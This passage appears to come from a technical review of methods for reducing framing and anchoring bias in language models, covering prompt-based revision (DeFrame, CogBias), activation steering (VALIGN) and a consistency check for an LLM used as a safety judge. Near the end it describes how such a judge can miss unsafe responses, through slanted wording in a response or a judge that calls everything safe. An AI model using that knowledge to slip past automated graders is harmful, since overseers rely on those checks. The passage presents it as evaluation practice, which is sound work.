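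Instructions can work well against other biases. In CogBias, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts reduced the tendency to choose an option because of its position, improving their measure by 40.5 points. But the prompts lowered accuracy on judgement biases, the family that includes anchoring, by 4.4 points, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that fixes order effects will also fix anchoring.

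### DeFrame: answering, rewording and revising

A model can also check its own answer against the opposite wording. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, applied this idea to social stereotypes. They compare how biased a model's answers are when a question has a positive wording and when it has a negative one:

framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

A value of 0 means equal bias under both, and the sign shows which wording produces more. The method uses only prompts and has three stages:

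1. The model answers the question. It then decides whether the wording is positive or negative, and rewrites the question with the opposite wording.
2. From the two versions, it writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
3. It revises its original answer using the guideline.

The method makes four calls to the model for each question. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, it reduced framing disparity by an average of 92% and bias by 93% across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

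Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the framing disparity for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns use BBQ's bias score, which runs from −100 to 100. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between rates of harmful responses on another benchmark.

| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.3 | −3.9 | −6.0 | 3.1 |
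| Revise the answer | 2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Add a guideline | 3.4 | −2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Add the opposite wording | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 |

Simply asking for a revision achieved much of the improvement, except on gender. The opposite wording, which is the distinctive part of the method, clearly helped on disability but made little difference elsewhere. For this model, a developer could get a good part of the benefit with two calls instead of four.

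The BBQ result also comes from questions that don't contain enough information for an answer, so "unknown" is always correct. A method that made a model answer "unknown" to everything would score perfectly. The wordings aren't always strictly equivalent either. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express related stereotypes, but one could be true without the other.

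### CogBias: subtracting a direction

The remaining methods change the values inside the network as it processes a prompt. They require no retraining, but they do require access to those values, which outside developers have for open models and not for commercial models available only through an interface.

As a model reads, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used these states to look for a direction that corresponds to a bias, and then moved the model away from it:

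1. Write pairs of prompts that contain the same task. One version encourages the model to trust a mental shortcut, and the other tells it to question the shortcut.
2. Record the hidden state at the end of every prompt.
3. Subtract the average state of the questioning prompts from the average state of the encouraging prompts. The result is the bias direction, v.
4. When the model answers new questions, subtract a multiple of v from its hidden state h in one layer:

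h′ = h − α · v

The multiplier α sets the strength. With the best settings, the method reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For judgement biases, the average reduction was 28%.

The loss of general ability varied greatly between the models. Across 25 tests, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average. Qwen lost 19 points with the settings for judgement biases, a very large loss for a modest reduction in those biases.

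The method also probably didn't find anything specific to anchoring or to any other bias. Random directions reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones, which were only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked nearly as well on another. Pushing a model's internal state in almost any direction may therefore disrupt its usual answers enough to lower the bias score. The best settings came from a search over 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model, and choosing the best of so many tends to make a method look better than it is.

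### VALIGN: a value direction and a filter

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a model's decisions steady by tying them to its self-reported values. Their benchmark covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They reworded each case in three ways: describing it in the language of a particular value, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, and making one option more vivid.

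Some of these changes go beyond wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which is arguably a different claim about the post.

The method, called VALIGN, works as follows:

1. Ask the model what values it uses when making decisions, and record its hidden state. After some cleaning, this gives a value direction, w.
2. Compare the hidden states for original and reworded cases, and find the four directions in which changes of time frame and vividness move them most. Call these v₁ to v₄.
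3. Before each new case, add an instruction to step back from how the situation is presented and rely on core values.
4. Add a multiple of w to the hidden state, then remove whatever part of the result lies along v₁ to v₄:

h* = h + α · w

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ

The last formula is a projection. As a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose h* is (3, 4) and vividness moves states only along the first axis. The projection gives (0, 4), and it would still give (0, 4) if a change in vividness moved h* to (5, 4).

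The table shows how often the decision changed when the researchers reworded a case.

| Model | No remedy | Told to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced the changes in all three models, though only slightly in Mistral. Part of this reduction may come from the models becoming more stable in general. Ordinary paraphrases with no deliberate slant also changed 11% to 23% of decisions on average across cases, depending on the model and type of rewording.

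Hwang, Kim and colleagues conclude that telling a model to be objective makes framing effects worse, but their figures suggest that the instruction may instead have made the answers close to random, which is a different failure from greater sensitivity to framing. With the instruction, decisions changed 51% to 53% of the time. Each case has two options, so a model that picked at random would change its decision 50% of the time.

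The parts of VALIGN depend on one another. Rewording the time frame changed 45.6% of Llama's decisions without the projection and 39.0% without the instruction to step back, both more than the 30.2% with no remedy. A developer who copied only part of the method could end up with a less stable model.

### A practical check for a judge

A team that uses a commercial model as a judge can't adjust its hidden states, but it can measure the judge's consistency and limit the errors that inconsistency causes. Suppose the team wants to know how many of 300 responses give prohibited guidance, and its judge is about as consistent as GPT-5-mini was in Hwang, Lee and colleagues' experiment.

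1. Choose the main question and the pass mark before grading. Take earlier scores, attempt numbers, labels and notes about consequences out of the prompt, and store them elsewhere.
2. Ask whether each response provides the guidance. In a separate conversation, ask whether it avoids providing it.
3. Ask the main question again in exactly the same words.
4. Compare the two kinds of disagreement. At GPT-5-mini's rates, the two polarities would conflict on about 17 responses (5.7%), and the repeated runs on 2 or 3 (0.8%). The wording is then responsible for most of the conflicts.
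5. Send the 17 responses to a person, without the judge's verdicts, so that the person isn't anchored by them.

The check takes 900 calls instead of 300. The repeated run is needed only when the judge, the prompt or the type of material changes, so routine grading takes 600 calls. If a person needs three minutes per response, reviewing the 17 conflicts takes 51 minutes, while grading all 300 responses by hand would take 15 hours.

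With 17 conflicts in 300, the true conflict rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 9%, so small differences between two judges mean little. But a team whose judge has a very high rate needs a different judge. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, contradicted itself on 71% of toxicity items, which would send 213 of 300 responses to a person.

If nobody can review the conflicts, the team can report the unsafe rate under each question, or the average of the two. In the earlier example, both models average 13%, which is a fairer summary than either ranking.

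A judge that gives scores has no opposite question to answer, so the team could instead describe the scale once from 1 to 5 and once from 5 to 1, and review any response whose two scores fall on different sides of the pass mark.

### Errors that the check misses

Reversing the question changes the judge's instructions but not the response being judged, so slanted wording that sways the judge in the response's favor will probably do so under both questions. The check would also miss a judge that calls every response safe, because its answers to the two questions never contradict each other.

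Removing earlier verdicts from the prompt also has a drawback, because some of them are right. The team can keep much of their value by comparing them with the new verdicts afterwards and reviewing the disagreements. The judge then reaches each verdict without having seen the other.

But independent judges can make the same mistakes. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance data, GPT-4.1 agreed with the old classifier in 313 of 441 cases when it had not seen the classifier's label. Both were right in only 167 of those cases (53%). A team that sent only the disagreements to a human reviewer would have missed the other 146, where both were wrong.

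To find errors like these, a person has to check some of the cases where the verdicts agree. In this dataset, a random sample of 20 would have contained about nine errors. Finding rarer errors takes a larger sample. If 8% of the agreed verdicts were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 19% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 2% of the time. At three minutes each, checking 50 would take two and a half hours, about three times as long as reviewing the 17 conflicts.
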